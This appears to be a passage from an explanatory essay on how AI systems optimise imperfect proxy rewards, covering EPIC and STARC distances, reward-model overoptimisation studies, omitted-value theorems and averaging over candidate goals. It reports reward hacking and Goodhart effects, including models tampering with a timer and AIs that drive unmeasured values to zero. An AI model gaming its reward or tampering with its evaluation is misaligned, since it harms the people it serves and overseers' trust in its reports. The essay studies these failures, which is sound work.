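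*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced a measure called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). The measure is unaffected by rescaling the reward or by potential shaping, neither of which changes which policies are best. Potential shaping gives each state s a potential Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. For example, a robot might earn extra reward for bringing Ruth to the cinema door and lose it when she leaves. Over a whole journey, these adjustments add up to an amount that depends only on where the journey began.

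EPIC converts both reward functions to a standard form that removes the shaping, then calculates the correlation ρ between them over a chosen distribution of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which ranges from 0 for functions that agree perfectly to 1 for exact opposites. EPIC is a pseudometric because equivalent functions can have a distance of 0 without being identical. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) also recommends pseudometrics for comparing rewards.

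The invented worlds are single outcomes with no steps between them, so there is no shaping to remove. The figures in the table come from applying EPIC's correlation formula directly to the worlds, counting each one equally.

| Case | Largest error | Smallest 2e bound after rescaling | Regret | Correlation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough proxy, four worlds | 99 | 80 | 40 | 0.22 |
| Pain-only proxy, four worlds | 106 | 200 | 200 | 0.89 |
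| Rough proxy, five worlds | 99 | 191 | 180 | 0.68 |

Unlike the largest error, the correlation distance clearly separates the proxy that leads to kinder contact from those that lead to disaster. But the distance depends on how much weight each world gets. If the companion world has a weight of one in a thousand and the other four share the rest equally, the rough proxy's distance is only 0.23, almost the same as if that world were left out. The AI would still choose the companion world and lose 180.

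Gleave and colleagues' regret bound takes this into account. They prove that an AI which follows the best policy for the wrong reward function loses at most

16 × K × ‖R‖ × D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward function and D is the EPIC distance. K measures how well the coverage distribution represents what the AI will do. If a policy makes some transition a thousand times as often as the coverage distribution includes it, K must be at least 1,000. The bound is then far too loose to be useful unless D is extremely small.

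EPIC can also find differences that a test run would miss. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but an AI has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The AI passes every test while A is available because it chooses A. If A becomes unavailable, it chooses C, the user's least favourite. EPIC compares the reward functions themselves, so it can detect the disagreement about B and C while A is still available.

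### STARC and worst-case regret

Skalse and colleagues criticise EPIC's bound because it compares the loss with the size of the reward function, which can be large even when no policy does much better than any other. They prefer to compare the loss with the gap between the best and worst possible returns. For example, a loss of 5 is large if the best policy earns only 6 more than the worst.

They proposed a family of measures called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison). To compare two reward functions, a STARC measure converts each to a standard form, scales it to a fixed size and measures the distance between them. The standard form removes potential shaping. It also removes differences in how reward is spread over an action's possible outcomes when the average reward is the same. Two functions have a STARC distance of 0 exactly when they rank all policies in the same order.

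The main theorem ties this distance to worst-case regret. Take any two policies such that the proxy rates the second at least as highly as the first, and suppose an AI switches from the first to the second. The true loss is at most

k × (best true return − worst true return) × d

where d is the STARC distance and k is a constant that doesn't depend on the reward functions. Skalse and colleagues call a measure with this property sound. STARC measures are also complete, meaning that some switch which the proxy approves of costs at least a smaller constant times the same quantities. As Skalse (2025), in *STARC*, a shorter account of the paper, puts it, the distance is small if and only if optimising either function would lead to similar outcomes.

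If d(U_H, V_H) is a STARC distance and it is large, then the worst-case regret is large too. This does not necessarily contradict Armstrong, because the worst case covers every pair of policies in one fixed environment, and an AI that maximises V_H may never face the worst pair.

In the example with four worlds, the rough proxy gives 1 to the best world. It also gives an average of 1 to a gamble with a 75% chance of kinder contact and a 25% chance of isolation, since 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1. The ideal values are 100 for the best world and 20 for the gamble, so an AI following the proxy could switch from the best world to the gamble and lose 80 in ideal value. No switch to a plan that the proxy scores at least as high can lose more, because the rescaled bound of 80 applies to any pair of plans. But if the AI could have kinder contact for certain, it would choose that and lose only 40.

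A large STARC distance is therefore compatible with a good choice. It shows that V_H would approve some bad switch, but Armstrong's claim is only about the option V_H ranks first. Gleave and colleagues give an extreme case in which the environment moves to a random state whatever the AI does. Every policy then earns the same, so regret is zero however bad the reward function is, and no distance measure can guarantee regret in every environment. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of regret is fairly strong and suggest that a weaker one might permit more differences between reward functions. The screening condition is weaker because it permits any mistake that doesn't rank a catastrophe first.

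The worst case still matters if the AI's options might change. Suppose a war or a shortage makes guaranteed kinder contact unattainable, so that the AI must choose between the best world and the gamble. The rough proxy would then give the AI no reason to avoid a 25% chance of isolation. A proxy with a very small STARC distance would limit the loss whichever policies became unavailable. But a proxy that merely meets the screening condition might depend on one acceptable world that later becomes unattainable. Armstrong's argument would be stronger if V_H scored many different acceptable worlds above the catastrophes.

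In experiments, STARC distance tracks regret fairly well. Skalse and colleagues compared 223 measures on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in randomly generated environments, each with 32 states and four actions. When both used the same method of scaling and measuring distance, EPIC had a correlation of 0.778 with regret and the STARC measure had a correlation of 0.856. The environments were tiny, and the researchers counted only the regret of optimal policies.

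STARC distances are harder to measure in larger environments. The researchers estimated them for a simulated arm that has to reach a target. The distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it is 0, but the estimate was about 0.9. The estimate for the true reward and its negative was about 1.7. The reward functions were in the right order, but nobody could have used the 0.9 to show that the first two were equivalent.

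### Low average error with high regret

Designers usually can't measure how far a proxy is from the true goal. They can measure training error, which is how far a learned function's scores are from the scores people gave in the data. Low training error doesn't guarantee low regret, because the data may contain few outcomes like the one the AI chooses.

Suppose V_H has an average squared error of m over the data, and one outcome makes up a share p of the data. That outcome contributes p times its own squared error to the average, so its error can be as large as √(m/p). If m is 1 and p is one in ten thousand, V_H can be wrong about that outcome by 100 and exactly right about everything else. If the outcome never appears in the data, m doesn't limit the error at all. When p is fixed and above zero, reducing m lowers the limit, but the smaller p is, the smaller m has to be to keep the error below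 a given size.

Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called Mirage to exploit this. In their maze, a simulated object has to get round a wall to reach a goal. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one distant spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. An object moving at random rarely reaches that spot, and an expert heading for the goal is even less likely to pass it.

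Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017 when measured on random movement, about half that of a reward function learned by fitting the true scores. It was 0.00005 when measured on the expert's movements, no more than the researchers' estimate of the distance between the true reward and itself. But policies trained on Mirage averaged −30.4, against −5.2 for policies trained on the true reward and −5.5 for those trained on the learned function. The researchers detected the problem by measuring the distance on a mixture of random and expert movements, in which the object often got past the wall and then wandered. The distance on that mixture was 0.397.

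Mirage is artificial, since the researchers designed it to defeat their own measure, but it shows that a reward function can agree with the true one almost everywhere people look and still send an AI to the wrong place. The companion world is similar, because data about Ruth's ordinary life would contain almost nothing to correct V_H's score of 8. The equivalent of the mixed test would be to ask people about lives very unlike their own, where their answers are least reliable.

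Work from 2026 shows explicitly how coverage matters for AI systems trained on human ratings. Lee and colleagues prove, under assumptions about coverage, that regret is bounded when the average error is low after removing any part shared by all the actions in a situation. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives a bound for models trained with human feedback in which one term is the square root of the reward model's training error multiplied by a factor that depends on the policy. The same training error can therefore permit different losses for different policies.

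The AI's own choices also change which errors matter, since accuracy in ordinary situations matters less once the AI stops bringing those situations about. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that optimising a learned reward produces a new policy, which encounters situations different from those in the original data. It therefore evaluates a learned reward by how much true reward the resulting policy earns, and links its bounds to the shape of the true reward near its maximum.

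Gleave and colleagues suggest another check for when the true reward is unavailable. Researchers could train several reward functions with different methods or data and see which ones cluster together, since larger clusters are more likely to be correct. This could expose an error that only one method makes. It would work less well for the companion world, because functions learned from similar records of human life would all lack the same evidence and might all rate Ruth as happy there.

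## What strong optimisation does to a proxy's errors

An error in V_H does harm only if it changes what the AI chooses. That becomes more likely as the AI searches more widely, because each extra option might be one that V_H badly overrates. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once somebody optimises it.

Armstrong's argument is about a very capable AI, which could compare an enormous number of worlds. The argument still holds if such a wide search only makes V_H's top scores a little too high. But if the search can turn a decent proxy into a disastrous one, the AI's intelligence is a reason to doubt the argument.

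### Why the highest score is usually too high

Suppose V_H gives each option its ideal value plus a random error, and that the values and the errors both follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the AI picks the highest-scoring option, the winning score will average about 2.2 with ten options, 4.6 with a thousand and 6.9 with a million. On average, half of the winning score is error. The winner's error tends to be positive, even though the errors average zero across all the options, because an option usually needs a positive error as well as a high value to come first.

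Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a general formula for this effect. When the values and errors are independent, follow bell curves and average zero,

expected ideal value = score × variance of values / (variance of values + variance of errors)

If the errors have nine times the variance of the values, an option's expected value is only a tenth of its score, but it still rises with the score. An AI that chose the top scorer from a million options would therefore do better on average than one that chose from ten, even though the option it chose would probably be worth much less than its score. This effect, known as regressional Goodhart, can't make a decent proxy dangerous by itself, so Armstrong can accept it.

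Gao and colleagues also describe three other forms from David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification. Extremal Goodhart occurs when an AI moves outside the range in which the proxy was accurate. For example, a model may learn that longer answers are better, which is true of ordinary answers, and then favour absurdly long ones. Two calls a week from friends may suit Ruth better than one, but an AI following a proxy that always scores more calls higher would keep her phone ringing all night.

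In causal Goodhart, the proxy correlates with the target but doesn't cause it. If Ruth takes photographs on evenings she enjoys, many photographs are a sign of a good evening, but making her take more won't improve a bad one. In adversarial Goodhart, the AI manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do this, and warned that their measurements might not hold for stronger ones. METR's 2025 report describes models that did something similar by tampering with a timer.

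### How much a proxy can leave out

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, imagine a "Golem Genie" that will enforce one moral theory throughout the universe, literally and forever. A genie told to maximise pleasure might fill the universe with tiny minds that repeat a single delightful experience. One told to minimise human suffering could painlessly kill everyone, and one told to satisfy human desires might rewire people to want only to lie on the ground. Each instruction covers something people care about but leaves out nearly everything else, just as the AI in the loneliness example considers only pain.

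Yudkowsky made a stronger claim in a 2009 essay, that leaving out even one value could ruin the future. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restates the claim with novelty as the missing value. In its example, a superintelligence with every human value except novelty finds the best possible day and repeats it for ever. The page does not predict this outcome, because engineers skilled enough to give an AI every value except novelty could almost surely stop it before they had finished the job. The example illustrates that a goal can include nearly everything people want and still rank a future they would hate above all others.

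The page also distinguishes an AI that has only some human values from one that has them all at a low weight. Low-weight values could start to guide the AI once its other goals were satisfied, but a missing value never would. Even a small preference for "free people getting what they want" might not be enough, because the AI's other preferences could distort it and the phrase can be read in many ways. The AI might grant every wish without safeguards, including someone's wish for the end of humanity, or it might govern people by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.

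These arguments are about what an AI ultimately cares about, and they do not require designers to list every human desire with its exact weight. *If Anyone Builds It* calls that approach hopeless but says people could in principle point an AI at whatever humans are trying to do. This resembles Armstrong's hope that an AI could aim at U_H and treat V_H as an estimate. But the page says this is beyond present training methods, which it describes as growing an AI rather than crafting one.

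Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, has doubted that a copy of human values needs to be so exact. One reason to share her doubt is that people's values are already inexact copies of one another's. Ruth's sister cares more about company and less about quiet than Ruth does. If she planned Ruth's life, Ruth would go to more Sunday lunches than she wanted, but that would not be a catastrophe.

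This comparison is less reassuring than it looks. Ruth's sister probably shares nearly all of Ruth's values to some degree, so her mistakes are mostly about how much weight each one gets. She also can't remake the world, so she never faces the extreme options that an AI might. The example supports the view that a proxy can safely have inaccurate weights, but it is weak evidence that a proxy can safely leave a value out.

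### A missing value and an underweighted one

Suppose an AI has 10 units of resources to divide between relieving Ruth's pain (p) and keeping her company (c). Her ideal function is ln p + ln c, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each extra unit of either good is worth less than the one before, and the value falls without limit as either good approaches zero. The best division is 5 and 5, with a value of 3.22.

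| Function the AI maximises | Pain relief | Company | Ideal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln p + ln c | 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| ln p + 0.1 ln c | 9.09 | 0.91 | 2.11 |
| ln p + 0.01 ln c | 9.90 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| ln p | 10 | 0 | falls without limit |
| p + 0.1c | 10 | 0 | falls without limit |

An AI optimising a proxy that gives company a tenth of its proper weight still leaves Ruth with nearly one unit of it. As the AI takes company away, each remaining unit contributes more to the proxy's score, until taking more would lower the score. If the proxy has no term for company, taking it away never lowers the score, so the AI takes all of it.

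This supports the distinction between missing values and low weights, but a low weight can still be too low. Each further tenfold cut in the weight lowers Ruth's ideal value by roughly another 2.3. If less than half a unit of company counts as a catastrophe, the proxy must give company at least one-nineteenth of its proper weight. That leaves a lot of room for error, as Armstrong's argument requires.

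The linear proxy, p + 0.1c, gives company the same relative weight as the proxy that left Ruth with 0.91 units of it. Maximising the linear proxy still leaves her with none, because each unit of pain relief adds 1 and each unit of company adds only 0.1, however little company she has. Even p + 0.99c would leave her with none. A designer who included every value, with nearly perfect weights, could therefore still cause the loneliness disaster by leaving out diminishing returns.

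The available options can make a mix of goods score highest even under a linear proxy, which doesn't itself reward balance. Suppose the AI could achieve any combination of pain relief p and company c in which p² + c² is at most 100, so that giving up a little pain relief near its maximum allows much more company. An AI maximising the proxy p + 0.1c would then choose 9.95 units of pain relief and 0.995 of company. Armstrong's weighted sum is therefore safest when the AI's options include good compromises, like Ruth's film with a friend.

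A proxy can also have the right weights and shape but define one of its terms wrongly. Suppose it counts artificial companions as company, and a unit of resources buys twice as much artificial company as human company. The AI will spend 5 units on pain relief, 5 on artificial companions and nothing on human contact. The proxy scores Ruth as having plenty of company, but if U_H counts only human company, the result is as bad as if the proxy had left company out.

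All this assumes that Ruth's ideal value falls without limit as company disappears. If the ideal were √p + √c instead, the best division would have a value of 4.47 and a life with no company 3.16, so leaving company out would be an ordinary mistake. Yudkowsky's claim is most plausible for values that nothing else can replace, and doubts like Grace's for values that other good things can make up for. People probably have both kinds, and for most of us human contact seems closer to the irreplaceable kind.

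### The omitted-attribute theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result about proxies that leave something out. They describe the world by a list of attributes, each of which a person would like to be higher. Their model makes several assumptions:

- The person's utility is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises.
- All the attributes compete for limited resources, so increasing any one of them uses up some of what is available.
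- Each attribute has a lowest possible level.
- The proxy depends on only some of the attributes, and rises with each of them.
- The robot keeps changing the world until its proxy score gets as close as possible to the highest attainable score, or grows without limit.

Their first theorem says that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest level. Suppose an omitted attribute were still above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly without changing the proxy score, then use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy counts. This would increase the proxy score, so the process could not have settled.

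An omitted attribute can reach its minimum without causing a disaster, as the square-root example showed. The second theorem therefore adds two conditions. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of utility, the feasible states with at least that utility form a compact set.) The second is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Under these conditions, the robot eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level, whichever attributes the proxy includes and however the robot optimises it.

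In a typical case, each further increase in an attribute adds less value relative to the resources it requires. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends online content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community, but the proxy measures only the first two. As the system optimises this proxy, overall value rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same happens when the proxy measures any other pair of these attributes.

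The same thing happens in the example with Ruth if she starts with 1 unit of pain relief and 9 of company. An AI that maximises pain relief first raises the ideal value from 2.20 to 3.22, because pain relief is what she lacks most at the start. Anyone judging the proxy by these early results would think it excellent. But the value falls back to 2.20 by the time she has 9 units of pain relief and 1 of company, and it keeps falling after that.

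The model makes the strong assumption that all attributes compete, so company never makes pain relief easier. But loneliness hurts, and an AI trying to relieve Ruth's pain might keep some of her friends around. An omitted value might therefore survive for a while if it is useful, although a capable AI could look for an easier way to stop loneliness from hurting.

The theorem applies to values that nobody included in the proxy. It does not directly refute Armstrong, because everyone knows that people value company and V_H would presumably include it. Designers can't detect a missing value by checking whether the proxy has worked so far, since the damage may come after a period of real improvement.

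### Ways out of the theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe several ways to avoid this result. One is to make the robot keep every omitted attribute at its present level. If Ruth's company must stay at 9 units, any increase in pain relief is a real improvement. But they acknowledge that this is difficult, because the robot would have to preserve many things that nobody had told it about.

People can also revise the proxy regularly or switch the robot off. This offers no guarantee against a wasteful robot, which might destroy a great deal of companionship for a tiny amount of pain relief before anyone could react. In the worst case, the best policy is to switch such a robot off immediately. This approach is more promising if the robot is efficient, meaning it lowers an omitted attribute only when doing so helps the proxy and never wastes the resources this frees.

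With an efficient robot, people can build the proxy from the attributes they currently care about most, relative to the resources each one takes. Small increases in the proxy then also increase true utility, and people change the proxy before further increases would reduce it. For Ruth, the proxy should start as pain relief, and the robot should stop increasing it when she has 5 units of each attribute. This works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to respond, and doesn't stop them from changing its goal.

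Combining the two methods gives the best result. At each step, the proxy contains the attributes that people care about most and least relative to the resources they use, and the robot holds the rest fixed. It trades the less valuable attributes for the more valuable ones until no further trade helps. Under some extra assumptions about the shape of the functions, this process converges on the best attainable state. But people must tell which attributes matter most to them at each step, so they need to know something about every attribute.

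### Danger from competence

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion without a list of attributes. They argue that a sufficiently capable AI pursuing almost any fixed goal defined only by outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want.

Suppose only one in 10^100 possible worlds is acceptable. An AI with an arbitrary goal would have that same chance of ranking an acceptable world first. Each yes-or-no answer from Ruth can at most double the chance, so twenty answers can raise it by a factor of about a million at most. Even two hundred answers would be far too few to make an acceptable world likely.

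In this model, the danger comes from the AI's competence. A robot that moves at random will probably fall over and lie on the floor, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot with a random goal would rearrange the world to suit that goal, and the result might look nothing like the world we know. Marklund and colleagues find that limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount can avoid catastrophe and produce valuable outcomes.

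The model assumes that the proxy contains nothing the AI later learns about its environment, so it describes an AI with a fixed V_H. If the AI kept revising V_H as it learned, the limit on what designers can supply in advance would matter less.

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) also propose a way to measure how bad an outcome is. They compare it with the value if nobody deploys the AI and the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. They object to comparing it with the best possible outcome because that does not distinguish a disappointment from a disaster. If the two reference values are 20 and −100, an AI that brings about a world worth −10 has lost a quarter of the difference between them. On this scale, a robot that breaks a vase does harm but is far from catastrophic. People would still have to choose how much of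 the difference counts as catastrophic.

### Rare errors and enormous ones

An omitted value is a systematic error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that random errors can also be dangerous if a few of them are enormous. They treat a proxy score as the true value plus an error, and study how likely extreme errors are.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as x grows. Suppose an option's proxy score is its true value plus an error, and both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the option scores 20, the likeliest explanation is a true value of about 10 and an error of about 10, because a single draw of 20 is far rarer than two draws of 10. Now suppose the errors are heavy-tailed, and the chance of an error above x is 1/x². An error above 20 happens once in 400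 options, whereas a true value above 10 happens about once in 10^23, so the option almost certainly has an ordinary true value and an error close to 20.

Kwa and colleagues prove this contrast for an AI that picks at random among the options scoring above some threshold. They assume the errors are independent of the true values. If the errors have sufficiently light tails and true value has no upper limit, raising the threshold raises the expected true value without limit. If the errors' tails are sufficiently heavy, and much heavier than those of the true values, raising the threshold eventually brings the expected true value back to the average of all the options, which is no better than picking from them at random.

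This second result is called catastrophic Goodhart, but whether it is a catastrophe depends on how bad the average option is. A language model chooses among answers it might ordinarily have written, and an average answer does little harm, so the search would merely be wasted. If an AI chose among all possible arrangements of matter, the same result would mean the end of humanity, because the average arrangement contains no people.

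Developers often try to limit such errors by keeping the new model close to the original. They measure the difference with KL divergence, the average of ln(P/Q) over the new model's outputs, where P and Q are the probabilities that the new and original models assign to an output. A penalty on KL divergence makes the new model less likely to produce outputs that the original rarely produces.

This penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original model gives a certain answer once in a million times, and the proxy mistakenly scores that answer at ten million. Raising its frequency to once in ten thousand increases the average score by 990, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0004, so the penalty is tiny. Kwa and colleagues prove that when scores are heavy-tailed, some model achieves an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If true value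 is light-tailed, such a model may be no better than the original.

With light tails, a bounded KL divergence allows only a bounded gain in average score. If the errors are also independent of the true values, and true value has no upper bound, relaxing the KL penalty raises expected true value without limit. This is the most favourable result for Armstrong, because V_H could then be wrong about almost every option and still become more useful with further optimisation.

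However, the errors must be independent of the true values. In one of their examples, true values follow a standard bell curve. The proxy is exactly right about very good and very bad options, but its errors on mediocre ones have a standard deviation of 2. These errors average zero at every true value, so the proxy is unbiased. But as the threshold rises, nearly all the options above it are mediocre ones with large positive errors, and their expected true value goes to zero. V_H might have this defect if it were accurate about familiar lives and erratic about strange ones.

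Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Most of their samples looked light-tailed, although one was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Using their highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35. A better search might find worse errors, since they could examine only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences.

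If each of Ruth's preferences contributes a score between 0 and 1, multiplied by a fixed weight, V_H can't overrate a world by more than the total weight. This bound rules out unlimited errors, but the companion world shows that a moderate error can be enough to make V_H rank the wrong world first.

### Measurements on reward models

Gao and colleagues made the classic measurements in 2022. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements as proxies, and optimised language models against them using reinforcement learning and best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

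With both methods, the true score first rose and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. For best-of-n, the true score followed the formula

true gain = d × (α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The gain is greatest at d = α/2β and disappears at twice that distance. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation, and more training data also helped. Larger language models did not over-optimise more than smaller ones, which is mildly reassuring, though the researchers tested only two sizes.

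Random noise with a bell-curve distribution would have made the true score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but not fall. Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal Goodhart, since optimisation produced answers unlike those in the training data. Kwa and colleagues, who found light tails, suspect that the errors were not independent of the true values. Excessive length, for example, can raise an answer's proxy score while making the answer worse.

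*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but that each round brings a smaller gain.

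*Chasing the Tail* (2025) tested proxies with errors in different parts of the range of answer quality. Errors among the best answers did little harm under light optimisation but ruined the results under heavy optimisation. A proxy that reversed the order of the worst answers could still guide training well, because in that test even the most overrated bad answer scored below every good one. This agrees with the screening condition, which concerns only what V_H ranks above the catastrophes.

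Proxies made from explicit criteria have the same problem. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a model trained on medical questions, with a checklist of criteria as its reward. Its true performance, measured on a different set of health questions, peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. By step 600 the gap between the two scores had grown from 29 to 44 points. In a similar test on science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak.

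In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model earned reward for surface features such as citations and legal language. Its proxy score rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while its true reward stayed near zero, so optimisation doesn't always help at first and do harm later. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, treats the divergence between a proxy and its target as something to measure in each case, because stronger optimisation doesn't always produce it.

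The most systematic recent study concerns how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the truth and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. They then selected the best of up to 8,192 answers. Their theory assumes that true values follow a bell curve, and predicts that the achievable gain grows roughly as

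√(the smaller of ln M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. For each proxy, they found the amount of selection that gave the highest true score. As they added data, these peaks closely followed the square root of ln M. The pattern persisted when random noise changed about a third of the labels, though the fit was slightly looser.

The achievable gain therefore grows very slowly with more data. If it were exactly proportional to √ln M, doubling the gain achievable with 600 comparisons would take about 130 billion comparisons. Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow only logarithmically with the number of comparisons. A larger K risks over-optimising the proxy, and a smaller one wastes some of the data.

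If we ignore the constants, 300 comparisons of Ruth's evenings would justify choosing the best of about 800 options. Choosing the best of a billion would require several hundred million comparisons. Even these figures assume that the options resemble the evenings she compared, which would not be true of a world where nobody meets anyone else.

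## Using uncertainty and caution to guard against errors in the proxy

Designers who know that V_H contains errors could have the AI consider many candidates for U_H instead of treating V_H as exact. The AI would give each candidate a probability and choose the plan with the highest average score. In his agenda, Armstrong refers to arguments that maximising an approximation of U_H causes no Goodhart problems if the AI accounts properly for its uncertainty, but he adds that other researchers dispute this. If the arguments are right, an AI with a rough V_H could avoid the worlds that V_H might badly overrate.

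### Averaging over candidates

Suppose the AI has two candidates for U_H and must choose between kinder contact and the companion world, where nobody meets another human. Kinder contact scores 3 under both candidates. The companion world scores 8 under the candidate that counts simulated companions as company, and −200 under the one that counts only human company.

If the candidate that insists on human company has probability p, the companion world's average score is

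8(1 − p) − 200p = 8 − 208p

The average falls below 3 when p is above 5/208, or about 2.4%. At 5%, the average is −2.4, so the AI chooses kinder contact, even though it thinks the rival candidate is nineteen times as likely to be right. At 1%, the average is 5.92, so the AI chooses the companion world.

Averaging is still much safer than following the more likely candidate, which would lead the AI to the companion world whenever p was below 50%. But the threshold depends on how negative a score the other candidate gives the companion world. If that score were −20 instead of −200, p would have to exceed about 18% for the AI to avoid that world. And if the designers never included a candidate that scores it negatively, p is zero and averaging doesn't steer the AI away from it.

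An AI that can ask questions does better. Suppose p is 1% and Ruth can tell the AI which candidate is right. The AI would then have a 99% chance of getting 8 and a 1% chance of getting 3, for an average of 7.95, so asking her raises its average by about 2 points. In a comment under Armstrong's *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made the general point that an AI that can gather information about the true reward will almost always do worse by simply optimising its current average. Armstrong agreed. But if p were zero, the AI would expect to learn nothing from Ruth and would have no reason to ask.

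### Armstrong's case for averaging

Armstrong's *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018) describes 1,005 things that people might care about. The AI knows that they care about five of them. It also knows that they care about exactly 100 of the other 1,000, but not which 100. It has a budget of 1,000 to divide between all these things, with diminishing returns on each. His figures fit a rule in which spending x on something raises it to a level of √x, which gives these results:

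| What the AI maximises | Level of each known value | Level of each uncertain one |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five known values | 14.1 | 0 |
| Expected average of the 105 that matter | 8.2 | 0.8 |
| Expected minimum of the 105 that matter | 1.0 | 1.0 |

An AI that maximises the average of the five known values devotes all its resources to them. Once the goal includes the 100 unidentified values, the AI gives some resources to every item, because each uncertain item has a one-in-ten chance of mattering. It still neglects items that take far more resources to raise. When Armstrong makes some of the uncertain items need 40 times as many, the AI leaves them barely above zero.

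He therefore changes the goal to the lowest level among the 105 values, to represent the idea that losing any one of them would be terrible. If only a few items are hard to raise, the AI neglects them on the chance that people don't care about them. If 40 are hard to raise, the chance that at least one of them matters is about 99%, so the AI raises everything to roughly the same level, only about 0.6. An AI maximising the average would have raised the five known values above 8.

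This model gives the AI a list of everything that might matter, and Armstrong acknowledges that a real AI might not have such a list. Every item on the list is either good or neutral, whereas a real AI might not know whether people wanted more or less of something. Armstrong said in replies to comments that the model doesn't deal with adversaries who exploit the AI's goal, or with values that change over time.

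In his 2019 post, he asks why averaging should ever seem dangerous. In his example, a robot can move one square left or right each turn. It gives a probability of 50.1% to a function that rewards it for each turn in the left square, and 49.9% to one that does so for the right square. The robot goes left and stays there forever, even though it considers the other function almost as likely.

Armstrong argues that this is the best policy. Imagine someone who wants the robot on the right, but has to choose its policy before knowing which function the robot will find likelier. She would rather it went all the way to one side than moved back and forth, because every turn spent crossing the middle earns nothing. The policy looks wrong to us, he says, because we know that human preferences are unlike these two functions. He concludes that people needn't unduly fear Goodhart effects if four conditions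 hold:

- The AI averages over the candidates instead of following the likeliest one.
- An ideal function is among the candidates, and the method of learning doesn't unfairly lower its probability.
- The designers have put the candidates on a common scale.
- If the ideal function has diminishing returns, the learning process takes this into account.

Armstrong thinks the condition about the ideal function is the hardest to ensure. Learning methods often favour simple candidates, and an accurate account of human values is unlikely to be simple. Suppose each extra yes-or-no detail in a candidate's description halves its starting probability, and specifying that company must be human takes six extra details. That candidate then starts at about 1.5%, which is too low to make the AI reject the companion world.

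Putting the candidates on a common scale can also introduce errors. Armstrong wants a common scale because an AI will otherwise focus on whichever candidate is the one where it can gain the most points for the least work. He admits that every standard method introduces small distortions, but in the case of the two worlds, one simple method introduces a large one. If the designers rescale each candidate's scores to run from 0 to 1, the candidate that gave the companion world −200 now gives it 0, and gives kinder contact 1. The other candidate does the reverse. The AI then rejects the companion world only if p is above 50%, because the rescaling has removed the information that one mistake would be far worse than the other.

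### Demski's objections

Abram Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, disputed that uncertainty solves the problem. He questioned why an average of several roughly right functions would be safe to optimise if one such function is not, since the average is itself only roughly right. It may withstand more optimisation before it fails, but he saw no reason to think it would never fail. Averaging also gives the AI only a weak incentive to hedge, since the AI will still choose an outcome that scores terribly on one candidate function if it scores moderately better on enough others.

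Demski's main technical objection concerns realizability, the assumption that one of the candidates is true. Updating probabilities on evidence by Bayes' rule often has good guarantees only under this assumption. Without it, the AI's beliefs might never settle, however much evidence it collects. He doubts that the assumption holds for human values, partly because people may have no true utility function, and partly because the world is far more complicated than any model an AI inside it could hold.

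He puts more trust in calibration, which means that nobody could improve the AI's estimates by systematically adjusting them up or down. If evenings that the AI scores at 8 turn out to be worth 6 on average, a calibrated learner will learn to expect 6. This helps correct the usual tendency of top scores to be too high. But calibration requires experience of many similar cases, and the AI has no record of worlds without human contact.

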